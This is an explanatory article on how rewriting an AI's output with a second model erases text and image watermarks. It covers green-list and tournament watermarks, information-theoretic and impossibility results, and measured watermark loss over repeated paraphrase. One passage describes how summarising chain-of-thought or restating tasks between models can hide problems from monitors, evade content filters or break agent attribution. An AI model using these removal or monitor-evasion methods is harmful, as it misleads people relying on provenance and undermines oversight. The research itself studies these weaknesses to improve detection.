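# Model-to-model laundering of AI outputs, and which safeguards survive it

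## What does it mean to launder an AI output through a second model?

When one AI model rewrites another's output, the meaning usually survives, but the evidence of where the text came from may not. Suppose a tenant asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to explain the notice period in a rental contract. Recent Claude models watermark their text with a hidden pattern of word choices, which a detector with a secret key can test for. The tenant pastes the answer into another company's model and asks for a friendlier version, which makes the same points in new words. When a newspaper later checks that version with Anthropic's detector, the detector finds no watermark.

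The detector is working correctly. It tests for word choices that Claude made, and too few of them remain. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page for users, lists paraphrase, translation and heavy editing among the reasons text from Claude may carry no detectable mark. The tenant needed neither the key nor any technical skill. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studies this everyday situation, in which the second model has no access to the key or the detector and receives only a text and a request to reword it.

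The second model, or *rewriter*, takes the first model's output and produces a new version with much the same meaning, such as a paraphrase, translation, summary or redrawn image. *Laundering* is rewriting that keeps the useful content but breaks its link to its source, whether or not anyone intended that.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes tokens as single characters, words or parts of phrases. Raschka's teaching slides, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (2026), follow one step for the words "The capital of Germany is". Software turns the five words into five ID numbers, and the model uses them to score every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token from them (here number 19846, "Berlin"), adds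 it to the sentence and feeds the longer sentence back into the model to produce the next token.

The model draws "Berlin" nearly every time, but other sentences have several plausible next words. For "The weather today is cold and", Raschka uses made-up probabilities of 0.50 for "grey", 0.30 for "overcast", 0.15 for "gloomy" and 0.05 for "cloudy". The model draws according to those odds, so in a thousand tries it would pick "grey" about five hundred times and "cloudy" about fifty. A model that always took the most likely word would never write the other three in that spot. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), sampling creates useful variation, which is also why the same request can produce different wording each time.

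Computers usually make such draws from a seed, a starting number that fixes all the draws that follow. In Raschka's example, seed 42 always gives "overcast" and seed 99 always gives "grey". Claude's watermark computes the seed from the secret key and the few words just before. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the choices still look random to a reader, and the method does not push the model towards words it would not otherwise have considered. But someone with the key can redo the calculation at each word and check how well the text matches.

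Raschka's toy detector shows how an edit weakens that agreement. Each word earns points that depend on the key, and a text counts as watermarked if its average is above 2. "The weather today is cold and grey" passes, but changing "today" to "now" and "grey" to "overcast" lowers the average to 1.71. A real detector needs far more than seven words, and its confidence grows with the length of the passage. The watermark also requires places where more than one word would fit. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect that word. The watermark therefore depends on choices that hardly matter to the reader, and a rewriter is free to make all of them again.

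### Provenance and monitoring

Watermarks serve *provenance*, which is evidence of where content came from and what has happened to it since. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions several users of this evidence, including journalists assessing a source, platforms deciding how to treat a post, and people trying to understand what they see online. They all see the content after strangers have copied, cropped and forwarded it, so the evidence has to survive handling by people who have no interest in preserving it.

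Anthropic's text watermark key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, identify the user, or show that a person or another company's model wrote the text. Anthropic also says it is arguable whether a text still counts as AI-generated after every word has been replaced. That is a fair point when a person rewrites a draft by hand, but it does not apply to the tenant's text, because a second model chose the new words and the result is as machine-made as before. If the second model's company also watermarks its output, its own detector might find that watermark, but Anthropic's would not, because the keys differ.

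*Monitoring* has another purpose, which is to find problems in a model's reasoning, outputs or actions, ideally before they do any damage. The monitor can be a person or another model. Even when it is clear which model a coding agent runs on, the monitor still has to detect whether the agent is about to delete the wrong database. Much of the useful evidence can be in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer or action. If another model condenses forty pages of that reasoning into one, the summary may keep the plan but omit the line about skipping a backup. The monitor then can't see how the agent arrived at its action, even though the model's identity is still clear.

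### Content kept, source evidence lost

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt Is Enough*, define laundering for pictures with invisible watermarks, which carry a payload, a short string of hidden bits. An image model receives a watermarked picture with a written request and renders a new picture. The picture has been laundered if the owner's decoder can no longer read the bits reliably and the new picture still looks like the old one and shows the same things. They take the term from research on information laundering, in which an intermediary passes on usable content while weakening its tie to the original. They tested the watermarks against six image editors from OpenAI and Google.

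Their yardstick for the payload is the bit error rate (BER), the share of hidden bits that the decoder gets wrong. At 0 it reads everything correctly. At 0.5 it does no better than tossing a coin. A higher rate than 0.5 is not a more thorough removal, because a decoder that errs on nine bits out of ten would be right on nine out of ten if its owner flipped every answer. Yang and colleagues therefore score removal by the distance from 0.5:

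R = 1 − 2 × |BER − 0.5|

Error rates of 0.4 and 0.6 both give a score of 0.8. Laundering requires R, computed over a whole set of images, to reach one threshold and the similarity between the images before and after to reach another.

Yang and colleagues use the term "ordinary destructive removal" for edits that destroy the content along with the watermark, as blurring a photograph until nobody can tell what it shows may well do. They call an edit benign if the picture survives and the watermark's payload remains readable. They set no universal thresholds, arguing that a single cut-off would obscure the trade-off between how well the content survives and how readable the payload remains. That seems right, but it means that whether a given rewrite counts as laundering depends on what somebody wants the content for. A redrawn street scene with garbled shop signs is good enough for a travel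 brochure. It is worthless as evidence of which shop stood on the corner, so for that purpose the redrawing has destroyed the content.

For text, Ameen and colleagues use a similar pair of measurements. Their detector returns a p-value, the probability that text without the watermark would match the key at least this well by chance. They count a removal when the p-value is below 0.05 for the original and at or above 0.05 for the rewrite. They also check whether the meaning survived by having a model convert each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scoring how close the two lists are. However, a rewrite with a p-value of 0.06 is not flagged but still holds some trace of the watermark, and the closeness score can be high for two sentences that differ by a "not", even though that word reverses the meaning.

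Laundering also differs from generating the content afresh, because the rewriter works from the first model's output. If the tenant had asked the second model the original question without showing it Claude's answer, the reply might have made the same points, but there would have been no link to Claude to break. The difference matters most when the rewriter is the weaker model, since a small model may be able to reword an argument it could never have found by itself. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from the finished text alone, especially for common questions that most models answer in much the same way.

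Yang and colleagues write about an attacker, but their two conditions concern only what went into the model and what came out. A translator, a copy editor or a student making notes can meet both without thinking about watermarks. The more words change, the more likely this is. According to Anthropic, light editing probably leaves part of the watermark in place, while a complete rewrite removes it. A second model that only corrects commas will therefore do little damage to the watermark, but one that also rephrases sentences can do a lot, and one that translates the text replaces every word.

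The same everyday tasks can also add a mark. Claude chooses every word of its translations, so a German essay by a human author comes out in English with Claude's watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the concern that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a release they drafted themselves may add an AI signature to it. The concern is sound for translation but looks somewhat overstated for pure proofreading, since Anthropic says that a handful of corrections might be too few to register. A rewriter can thus remove a true sign of one source and leave a sign of another that is easy to misread. Yang and colleagues use the term provenance substitution for cases where an image loses its original payload and comes back with verified provenance from the editing company.

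### Where the evidence can sit

How much a rewriter can erase depends on where the evidence is. A *surface signal* is in the exact words, pixels or sound samples, which can change while the meaning stays the same. Claude's watermark is a surface signal because "grey" and "overcast" mean the same thing in the sentence, but perhaps only one of them fits the key.

A *meaning-level signal* lies in what the content says or does. An email that asks for the reader's bank password still asks for it after translation into Polish, because a faithful translation keeps the request. Some techniques fall between surface-level and meaning-level signals. *PostMark* (2024) describes a watermark that uses a model of a finished text's meaning to select suitable words, then works them into the text. Because the selection depends on meaning, a paraphrase should produce a similar list of words. The words themselves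 are still part of the surface, so a rewriter can replace them.

A *side record* is evidence outside the content, such as a log, a signature or an access token. The most familiar example for media files is signed metadata. Under C2PA, the main standard, a company attaches a cryptographically signed note to a file stating where it came from. The note can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it travels with the file and is easily lost. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways this can happen. A log on the provider's own server avoids this problem because nobody downstream can alter or delete it, but matching reworded text to the log is difficult. A journalist with a reworded paragraph has no entry number to look up, so the record of the original may go unused unless somebody searches the log by meaning.

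One output can carry all of these. A picture from ChatGPT has a watermark in its pixels, a signed note in its file and a subject that anyone can see. OpenAI combines the watermark and the note because a watermark may survive a screenshot that strips the note. Redrawing is a harder test than a screenshot because it produces new pixels in a new file, which puts both the watermark and the note at risk.

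### Five safeguards and their rewriters

The effects of laundering are clearest for watermarks, because researchers can compare a detector's score before and after laundering. Laundering may also undermine training-data tracing, chain-of-thought monitoring, content filters and the attribution of agents' actions. These safeguards rely on surface signals, meaning-level signals and side records in different proportions, so findings about watermarks may not apply to them.

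For watermarks, the rewriter is whichever model a user, editor or translator uses next, and it might erase the pattern in the words or pixels. In training-data tracing, investigators try to establish which material a model learned from. That material can include other models' outputs, and training on them is called distillation. Here the rewriter is a model that rewords the material before training, and it might erase the exact phrases or hidden marks that investigators look for.

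In chain-of-thought monitoring, the rewriter is a model that summarises or paraphrases the reasoning before it reaches the monitor, and it might erase a passing remark that would have revealed a problem. Content filters screen requests and answers for material that a provider does not allow. A model that restates a task before handing it to another model might erase the wording or context that would have triggered the filter. Agent attribution means finding out who is behind the action of an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. Here the rewriter is an intermediate agent that passes on an instruction in its own words, and it might erase the connection between the final action and the person who asked for it.

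## Why does rewriting erase some evidence and leave the rest?

Claude wrote the tenant's rental advice (the original, X) with a watermark based on a secret key (the source, S). A second model rewrote it into a friendlier version (the rewrite, Y), and the newspaper has only Y. Information theory limits how much any detector can learn about S from Y.

*Mutual information*, written I(S;X), measures how much uncertainty about S disappears for someone who sees X. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If two keys are equally likely and X reveals which one Claude used, I(S;X) is 1 bit. If X would look the same with either key, it is 0. According to the data processing inequality, handing X to a second model cannot raise the figure:

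I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

The proof is short. One can add up what X and Y together reveal about S by starting from either text, and the totals must agree:

I(S;X) + I(S;Y|X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X|Y)

The term I(S;Y|X) is the information Y adds about the key, S, for someone who already has X. It is zero because the rewriter's only information about the key came from X. The last term, I(S;X|Y), can't be negative, so I(S;Y) can't be larger than I(S;X).

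That rules out a gain but does not explain the loss. Suppose the rewriter first reduces X to its meaning M and then writes Y from M alone. The same inequality now gives I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;M). Claude's key determines the choice among words that suit the sentence about equally well, so ideally it doesn't affect the text's meaning. In that case I(S;M) is zero, so I(S;Y) is zero too, and neither a better detector nor a longer text would help.

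### A one-bit mark

Real rewriters keep some of the original wording, so the loss is usually partial. Suppose a secret bit decides how "The weather today is cold and" ends, with "grey" for 0 and "overcast" for 1. The rewriter sometimes keeps the word and otherwise picks one of the two by coin toss. A word picked by coin toss still matches the bit half the time, so if the rewriter does this to half of the words, a quarter of all the words end up wrong. If e is the chance of a wrong word, the information left is 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the remaining uncertainty about the bit.

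| Chance that the rewriter redraws the word | Chance that the word is wrong | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The information falls faster than the number of surviving words. When the share of redrawn words rises from 80% to 90%, the share of untouched words halves, but the information drops to a quarter. *Catch-22*, a paper that treats editing as noise, derives a similar quadratic law for watermarks that act on single tokens. If a second rewriter also redraws half of the words, the 0.19 bits in the table shrink to about 0.05.

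A longer text can make up for much of this. If a hundred words all carry the same bit and the rewriter redraws half of them, a majority vote gets the bit wrong less than once in a million tries. Keeping the error rate to one in a hundred takes about 130 words when the rewriter redraws 80% of them, and about 540 when it redraws 90%. If it redraws all of them, each vote is random, so adding more words doesn't help.

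Yang and colleagues, who studied watermarked pictures, turn leftover information into an error rate with a form of Fano's inequality. For a payload of k independent hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, even the best possible decoder has an average error rate of at least

(1/k) × Σ h⁻¹(1 − I(bⱼ;y))

Here bⱼ is one bit of the hidden payload, y is the redrawn picture, and h⁻¹ converts an uncertainty back into an error rate between 0 and 0.5. If the picture holds 0.1 bits of information about each payload bit, the decoder gets at least 32% of them wrong. If it holds 0.01 bits, the decoder gets at least 44% wrong.

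To apply this, they assume that an image editor turns the picture into an internal representation of its objects, layout and appearance, which holds little else about the payload. They call this an abstraction and do not claim to know how commercial editors work inside. Their measurements suggest that the assumption fits some cases better than others. After editing by one Google model, one of the three watermarks had an error rate of only 0.12. By the same inequality, the output must have held almost half a bit of information about each payload bit, so that editor passed on far more than the visible scene.

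### How far is machine text from human text?

A broader argument covers detectors of every kind, including those that look for AI text without any watermark. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tie a detector's performance to the *total variation distance* (TV) between AI text and human text. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of writer give to any set of texts. It is 0 if their texts follow the same statistics and 1 if they never overlap. The measure of performance is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, and it satisfies

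AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the share of AI texts that a detector catches at a given threshold. That share can exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), because TV is the largest possible gap between the probabilities of AI text and human text falling in the same set, and the flagged texts are one such set. The share also can't exceed 1. Adding up the highest possible catch rate over all false positive rates gives the formula for the maximum AUROC. With a TV of 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Catching 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

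The bound is mathematically sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires the distance to shrink as models improve, and the evidence for that is rather thin. Sadasivan and colleagues compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with text from the web and found that the larger models came closer to the web text. To make the distance feasible to estimate, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Grouping is itself a processing step, so it can reduce the distance but not increase it. Two kinds of text can therefore have similar sequences of groups and still differ plainly in their words.

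For watermarked text the bound permits nearly perfect detection, because a watermark can push AI text a long way from human text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes watermarking as a way to create the missing distance artificially. So Sadasivan and colleagues apply the bound to the rewrites instead. They compare a model's paraphrases of a given text with people's paraphrases of it:

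P(model's paraphrase flagged) ≤ P(human paraphrase flagged) + TV

If a detector flags 1% of human paraphrases, and the total variation distance between human and model paraphrases is 0.1, it can flag at most 11% of the model's paraphrases. To flag more than that, it would have to wrongly flag more than 1% of the human ones.

One objection is that software computes its "random" choices from a seed, so a model can produce only a tiny part of all possible texts, and the distance between its output and human writing is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. Anthropic's detector can recompute Claude's seeds from the key, but those seeds don't help it detect words that a second model chose using its own seeds.

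Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answer the pessimism with more text. A single post may reveal little about whether a bot runs a social media account, but an investigator can collect hundreds. For independent samples, the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. If a single sample has distance δ, the number needed for an AUROC of ε grows at least in proportion to

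(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

For a distance of 0.1 and a target of 0.9, detection takes about 230 samples, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving the distance quadruples the number. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same kind of writer together. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

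Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several more essays to test. Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependent sentences in a second theorem, which requires more samples. The objection about the single essay still seems right, and it limits how much detection can be guaranteed. The amount of text needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance, so no fixed length is enough for every small distance. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) nevertheless reads Chakraborty and colleagues' result as implying that about 500 words should suffice even when the distance is very small.

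The reply has a more basic limit when applied to laundering. It concerns the difference between human and machine text, and the tenant's rewritten text is still machine-made. With enough of that text, a detector might well establish that some model wrote it, but this would not show whether the first draft came from Claude. If the second model worked only from the meaning, its rewrites of watermarked and unwatermarked drafts follow the same statistics. The relevant δ is then exactly zero, so collecting more text does not help.

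### Wandering among equally good answers

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves an impossibility result for strong watermarks without assuming that the rewriter can separate meaning from wording. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the output, and weak if it withstands only a specified set of changes. The theorem rules out strong watermarks when the rewriter has a quality judge that can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the request, and a source of small random changes that has a reasonable chance of preserving quality.

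In the proof, all sufficiently good answers to a request are points on a map, and a path connects two points if one small change turns one answer into the other. A watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small part of this map, since it would otherwise flag many answers that were never marked. A person starts from the watermarked answer, makes random changes and keeps only those that the judge accepts. If the paths connect the whole map, then after enough steps the current answer no longer depends on the original one. The watermark key influenced only the original answer, so the final answer is independent of the key, and the detector flags it no more often than unwatermarked text.

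In the simplest version, the method succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false positive rate. That is 45% if the detector wrongly flags one text in ten. The probability is halved because Zhang and colleagues assume good connections only among answers of at least median quality, and about half of the watermarked answers start below that. If the good connections extend to lower-quality answers, the probability approaches 1 − ε. The walk can't move if a request has only one acceptable answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway.

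The walk preserves quality but not necessarily meaning. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, the result only has to be another essay that would get the same grade. A walk that turns an essay on the causes of a war into an equally good one on its consequences removes the watermark, but it doesn't launder the original essay, because the content is gone. If the judge also required the original meaning, the set of acceptable answers would be much smaller, and the walk might no longer be able to get from one part of it to another.

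*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks. The best automated quality judge reached an F1 score of 77.4% against 795 human verdicts on whether an edited text was still as good as its original. F1 penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected edits, and such errors accumulate over a walk of hundreds of steps. On average, the walks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases, and the figure fell to 10.5% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

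To test whether repeated edits erase the traces of the original text, Harel-Canada and colleagues gave models an edited text and two candidate originals and asked which one it came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, on texts that had been edited up to a thousand times. The researchers also doubt that edits can turn any good answer into any other while keeping every intermediate version good. There may be no such path, for example, from a story like *Star Wars* to one like *The Lord of the Rings*.

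These results count against the random walk as a practical method more than against laundering in general. The best judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, which is old by now, and the final reviewers were ten volunteers. More importantly, a rewrite can remove the mark even if it is still traceable to the original text, because it only has to redraw the choices that carry the mark. The tracing test could succeed because an edited story kept its plot and characters, which a laundered text is supposed to keep anyway. Everyday laundering doesn't need an automated judge either, since the tenant can read the friendlier version and see whether it still makes sense.

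Zhang and colleagues also require the rewriter to be weaker than the source. If it were equally capable, its owner could ignore the watermarked answer and generate a new one, and the theorem would be trivial. In their main experiment, the rewriter was much weaker than the model that wrote the texts. When the weaker model wrote 40 passages by itself, GPT-4 preferred the stronger model's version every time. The weaker model could still make acceptable edits a few words at a time.

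Sadasivan and colleagues point out that people may launder a text because the watermarked model is more powerful or specially trained for the task, which makes its answer useful even if a weaker model has to reword it. The rewriter still needs some competence, because if it misunderstands a legal condition, it may remove the condition along with the watermark. As the gap between the two models closes, laundering becomes easier, but there is less reason to do it. Many people who use a model to rewrite text only want something like a shorter email and have no intention of removing a watermark.

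### Robust or imperceptible

*Fragile by Design* (Falahati and Golab, 2025) models watermarking as a game against a paraphraser and proves that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. The conflict is clearest when the paraphraser works only from meaning. If a watermarked text and an unwatermarked one mean the same thing, such a paraphraser produces the same range of rewrites from both, so the detector has to treat those rewrites alike. It must either flag rewrites of text that never had a watermark or miss rewrites of text that did.

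Similar theorems differ mainly in what they assume. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no image watermarking scheme can at once flag marked images, pass unmarked ones, stay undetectable without the key and survive every change that preserves quality. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) proves that a universal eraser exists for any reliable watermark that barely affects text quality, and gives a counterexample for watermarks that affect it more. Zhang and colleagues note that this earlier theorem allows the eraser unlimited time and samples from the unwatermarked model. Anyone with that access would have little need to launder text.

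The counterexample suggests that a watermark could survive rewriting if the key influenced what the text means. *SAMark* (2026) ties the watermark in each sentence to that sentence's meaning, so rewording or reordering a paragraph should leave much of it in place. The independence assumption behind the zero in the data processing argument then no longer holds. But generators restricted to a limited set of meanings tend to repeat earlier phrases and sentences, so *SAMark* adds a filter to keep the candidates varied. According to *Catch-22*, the signal in such sentence-level schemes shrinks as edits change the meaning category of more sentences, so a loose paraphrase still weakens it.

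*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that signals at higher levels of abstraction are more robust. It also reports that robust watermarks are inherently easier to forge. This is plausible, because a mark that survives heavy editing also survives edits that change the message. Somebody could alter Claude's rental advice until it was wrong, and the detector would still attribute it to Claude. Falahati and Golab propose measuring robustness and distortion of meaning together, which seems more useful than measuring robustness alone.

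### Codes that survive some editing

Designers can respond to these theorems by promising less. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs a watermark that nobody without the key can feasibly detect and that survives cropping and a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong, much as the majority vote recovered the single bit. Ordinary codes have regularities that would reveal the watermark. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key, so a model can use them in place of its usual random draws.

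The secrecy relies on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, mainly *learning parity with noise*, which involves recovering a hidden string from many equations about it, some of them false. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), a follow-up, extends the approach to a bounded share of insertions as well. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because it is what Zhang and colleagues call a weak watermark, which withstands a stated amount of damage but comes with no guarantee against unlimited rewriting.

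Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that the exact limit on the share of altered symbols a code can withstand is 1 − 1/q for an alphabet of q symbols. That is half for bits and three quarters for an alphabet of four. Their proof considers an editor who replaces every symbol with a random one, which produces a completely random string. No detector can both withstand this much editing and rarely flag unmarked strings, because it would have to accept the string to do the first and reject it to do the second. Even a detector allowed to wrongly flag half of all random strings would miss about half of the edited ones.

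Francati and colleagues construct a code that works below the limit if the strings are long enough. Their threshold for bits matches the bottom row of the one-bit table. To alter half of the bits by random redrawing, a rewriter must redraw all of them, because half of the new bits match the old ones by chance. A watermark can therefore, in principle, survive a rewriter that redraws 90% of the choices if the text is very long.

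In practice the margin may be smaller. The codes handle scattered random errors or a limited number of edits, whereas a paraphraser merges sentences, moves clauses and changes whole phrases together. Hidden bits can also change much more than the visible content. When Francati and colleagues cropped and resized images watermarked with a pseudorandom code, the pictures looked intact, but about half of the hidden bits flipped and the decoder could no longer recover the watermark. How well text and image watermarks survive actual rewriting models has to be measured.

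### What the theorems leave untouched

The same mathematics explains why evidence in the content itself survives a faithful rewrite. If a reader can work out from Y everything that X meant, they can also work out anything that follows from that meaning. Suppose Claude's answer gave the tenant a notice period of three months when the contract stated two. A faithful rewrite repeats the mistake, and a lawyer can find it without a key or a detector. A rewriter could remove this evidence only by changing the advice.

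Evidence in a text's meaning survives only as far as the rewrite preserves that meaning. The data processing inequality applies here too, so if a summary omits the notice period, nobody can recover it from the summary. Meaning is also poor evidence of who wrote a text. A wrong notice period shows that the advice is bad, but another model or a paralegal could have made the same mistake.

Side records survive rewriting because the inequality limits only what Y alone reveals about S, and a log on Anthropic's server never passed through the second model. An investigator still has to find the right log entry by meaning. The tracing test by Harel-Canada and colleagues was an easy version of this task, with only two candidates, one of which was always the true original. A provider's log might hold thousands of answers about notice periods, most of them giving much the same advice.

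## How much of a watermark is left after a second model rewrites the content?

A single full rewrite usually removes most of a text watermark that depends on word choice. Newer watermarks that depend on the meaning of whole sentences survive more often, but they take far more computing to produce. Their detection rates have also tended to drop when other researchers repeated the tests. Results for pictures vary more, because some image editors copy fine detail and others repaint it.

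### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the design that many later studies use as a baseline. Each time the model is about to write a token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines the preceding token, or several of them, with a secret key and hashes the result. A hash turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
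2. It uses that number as a seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list often holds a quarter or a half of all tokens.
3. It adds a small constant to the model's score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from those probabilities in the usual way.

A constant of 2 makes each green token about seven times as likely relative to the red ones. In Raschka's weather sentence, "overcast" had a probability of 30%. If it were the only green word among the four candidates, its probability would rise to 76%. The boost has little effect on near-certain words. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% and lands on the red list, the model still writes it more than 99% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, but that version could stop a model from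 writing "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the list for every position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its expected value. In one example, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. Without the watermark, the probability of that is about 6 in 100 trillion.

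With a threshold of z = 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In a test on 200-token passages, it caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones at that threshold. The detector mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, often because the model was reciting something from its training data.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, changes how the software draws each token but leaves the model's scores alone. The company's 2024 *Nature* paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describes the method. A seed again comes from the key and the recent text. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off in knockout rounds. The seed gives every token a random score for each round, such as 0 or 1. The token with the higher score wins each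 pairing, and the software breaks ties at random.

For the weather sentence, the four draws might be "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "gloomy". If "overcast" scores 1 in the first round and the other words score 0, "overcast" beats the first "grey". The second "grey" ties with "gloomy" and might win on a coin toss. The final uses fresh scores. If "grey" now scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, the model writes "grey".

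The detector recomputes each word's score and averages the scores across the text. Tournament winners tend to score higher than words chosen without the key, so a high average over a long text suggests a watermark. Across many keys, each word still appears with about the probability the model assigned it, so readers see no systematic preference for particular words.

### Why new wording breaks both

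Both detectors compute their seeds from the text they are given, so a token keeps its score only if it and the tokens that set its seed all remain. Suppose the seed depends on the four preceding tokens, and a rewriter keeps each token independently with a probability of one half. The probability that all five tokens remain is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The other scores are as random as those of unmarked text.

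If the rewriter keeps nine tokens in ten, 59% of these five-token runs survive, so light editing damages the watermark much less. Real paraphrases also keep groups of adjacent words. The tenant's friendlier version probably still contains "notice period" and the landlord's full name, so more runs survive than calculated.

A shorter window would help. If the seed depends on only one preceding token, a quarter of the pairs survive when the rewriter keeps half of the tokens. But an outsider could then learn the lists more easily by studying the model's output, as Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. When the scheme has to stay secret, they recommend a window of four in which a single token sets the seed, so changing one of the others often leaves the seed unchanged.

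### Up to five rewrites in a row

In *Chainwash*, Ameen and colleagues measured how much of a watermark is lost over repeated rewriting. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts from blanks and can fill them in any order, and watermarked its output with a version of the green list adapted to that way of writing. The model generated 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens each, including answers to finance questions and summaries of news and meetings. Four small open models then reworded each text in five styles: a plain paraphrase, a more conversational version, a simpler one, an academic one, and a summary expanded back to full length. Each model kept rewriting its own output, for up to five rewrites in total, which produced 160,500 rewritten texts.

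The detector found the watermark in 87.9% of the originals and, after one rewrite, in 14% to 41% of the texts, depending on the rewriter and the style. The abstract gives a detection rate of 4.86% after five rewrites, which fits only the two most effective of the twenty combinations of rewriter and style, where detection fell by 83.3 percentage points. The average detection rates for the four rewriters after five rewrites were in the low teens of percent. In the least effective combination, in which one of the models made the text more conversational, about a third of the texts still had a detectable watermark after five rewrites.

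The p-value threshold of 0.05 flags about 5% of unmarked text by chance. A detection rate of 4.86% is therefore what we would expect if no watermark were left, and a rate in the low teens is only two to three times the chance level. The threshold is also far too loose for accusing anyone, because a university that checked a thousand honest essays would flag about fifty of them. A stricter threshold would catch even fewer of the rewritten texts.

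The size of the rewriting model made little difference. After five rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model removed 77 percentage points on average, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family removed 76. The score for similarity in meaning, which has a maximum of 1, was above 0.92 after one round and about 0.86 after five.

The share of green tokens shows the loss more directly than the detection rate does. It was 0.374 in the originals, compared with an expected 0.25 in unmarked text. One rewrite lowered it to 0.282, removing 74% of the excess over 0.25. Five rewrites lowered it to 0.267, removing 86%.

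Most of the damage happened in the first round. If every rewrite replaced the same proportion of words at random, the first would leave 26% of the excess, the second 7% and the third 2%. The measured figures were 26%, 20% and 15%, and the decline then almost stopped. Some wording must have survived every round, most likely names, technical terms and set phrases. These rewriters' ordinary prose may also contain slightly more than 25% green tokens, in which case part of the remainder was never a watermark. Ameen and colleagues use the theoretical 25% as their baseline, so their figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

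Ameen and colleagues tested only one watermark on one source model, with a boost of 3. The watermark's developers had used a stronger boost of 4 when they reported detection above 99% on fresh text. A stronger boost would probably leave more of the signal after a rewrite, but somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

### Does a longer text bring the watermark back?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in their 2023 study of reliability. Paraphrases tend to reuse fragments of the original, so the green share stays slightly above chance, and a long enough text makes even a slight excess detectable. If each token is a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is

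T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

The *Chainwash* averages can be put into this formula.

| Version of the text | Green share | z-score at 300 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.374 | 5.0 | about 190 |
| After one rewrite | 0.282 | 1.3 | about 2,900 |
| After five rewrites | 0.267 | 0.7 | about 9,900 |

The last figure corresponds to 33 texts of the length that Ameen and colleagues used. The real requirement is probably higher, because the calculation treats tokens as independent, which they are not. If a text repeats a phrase, the phrase gets the same score every time, so the repeats add no new evidence.

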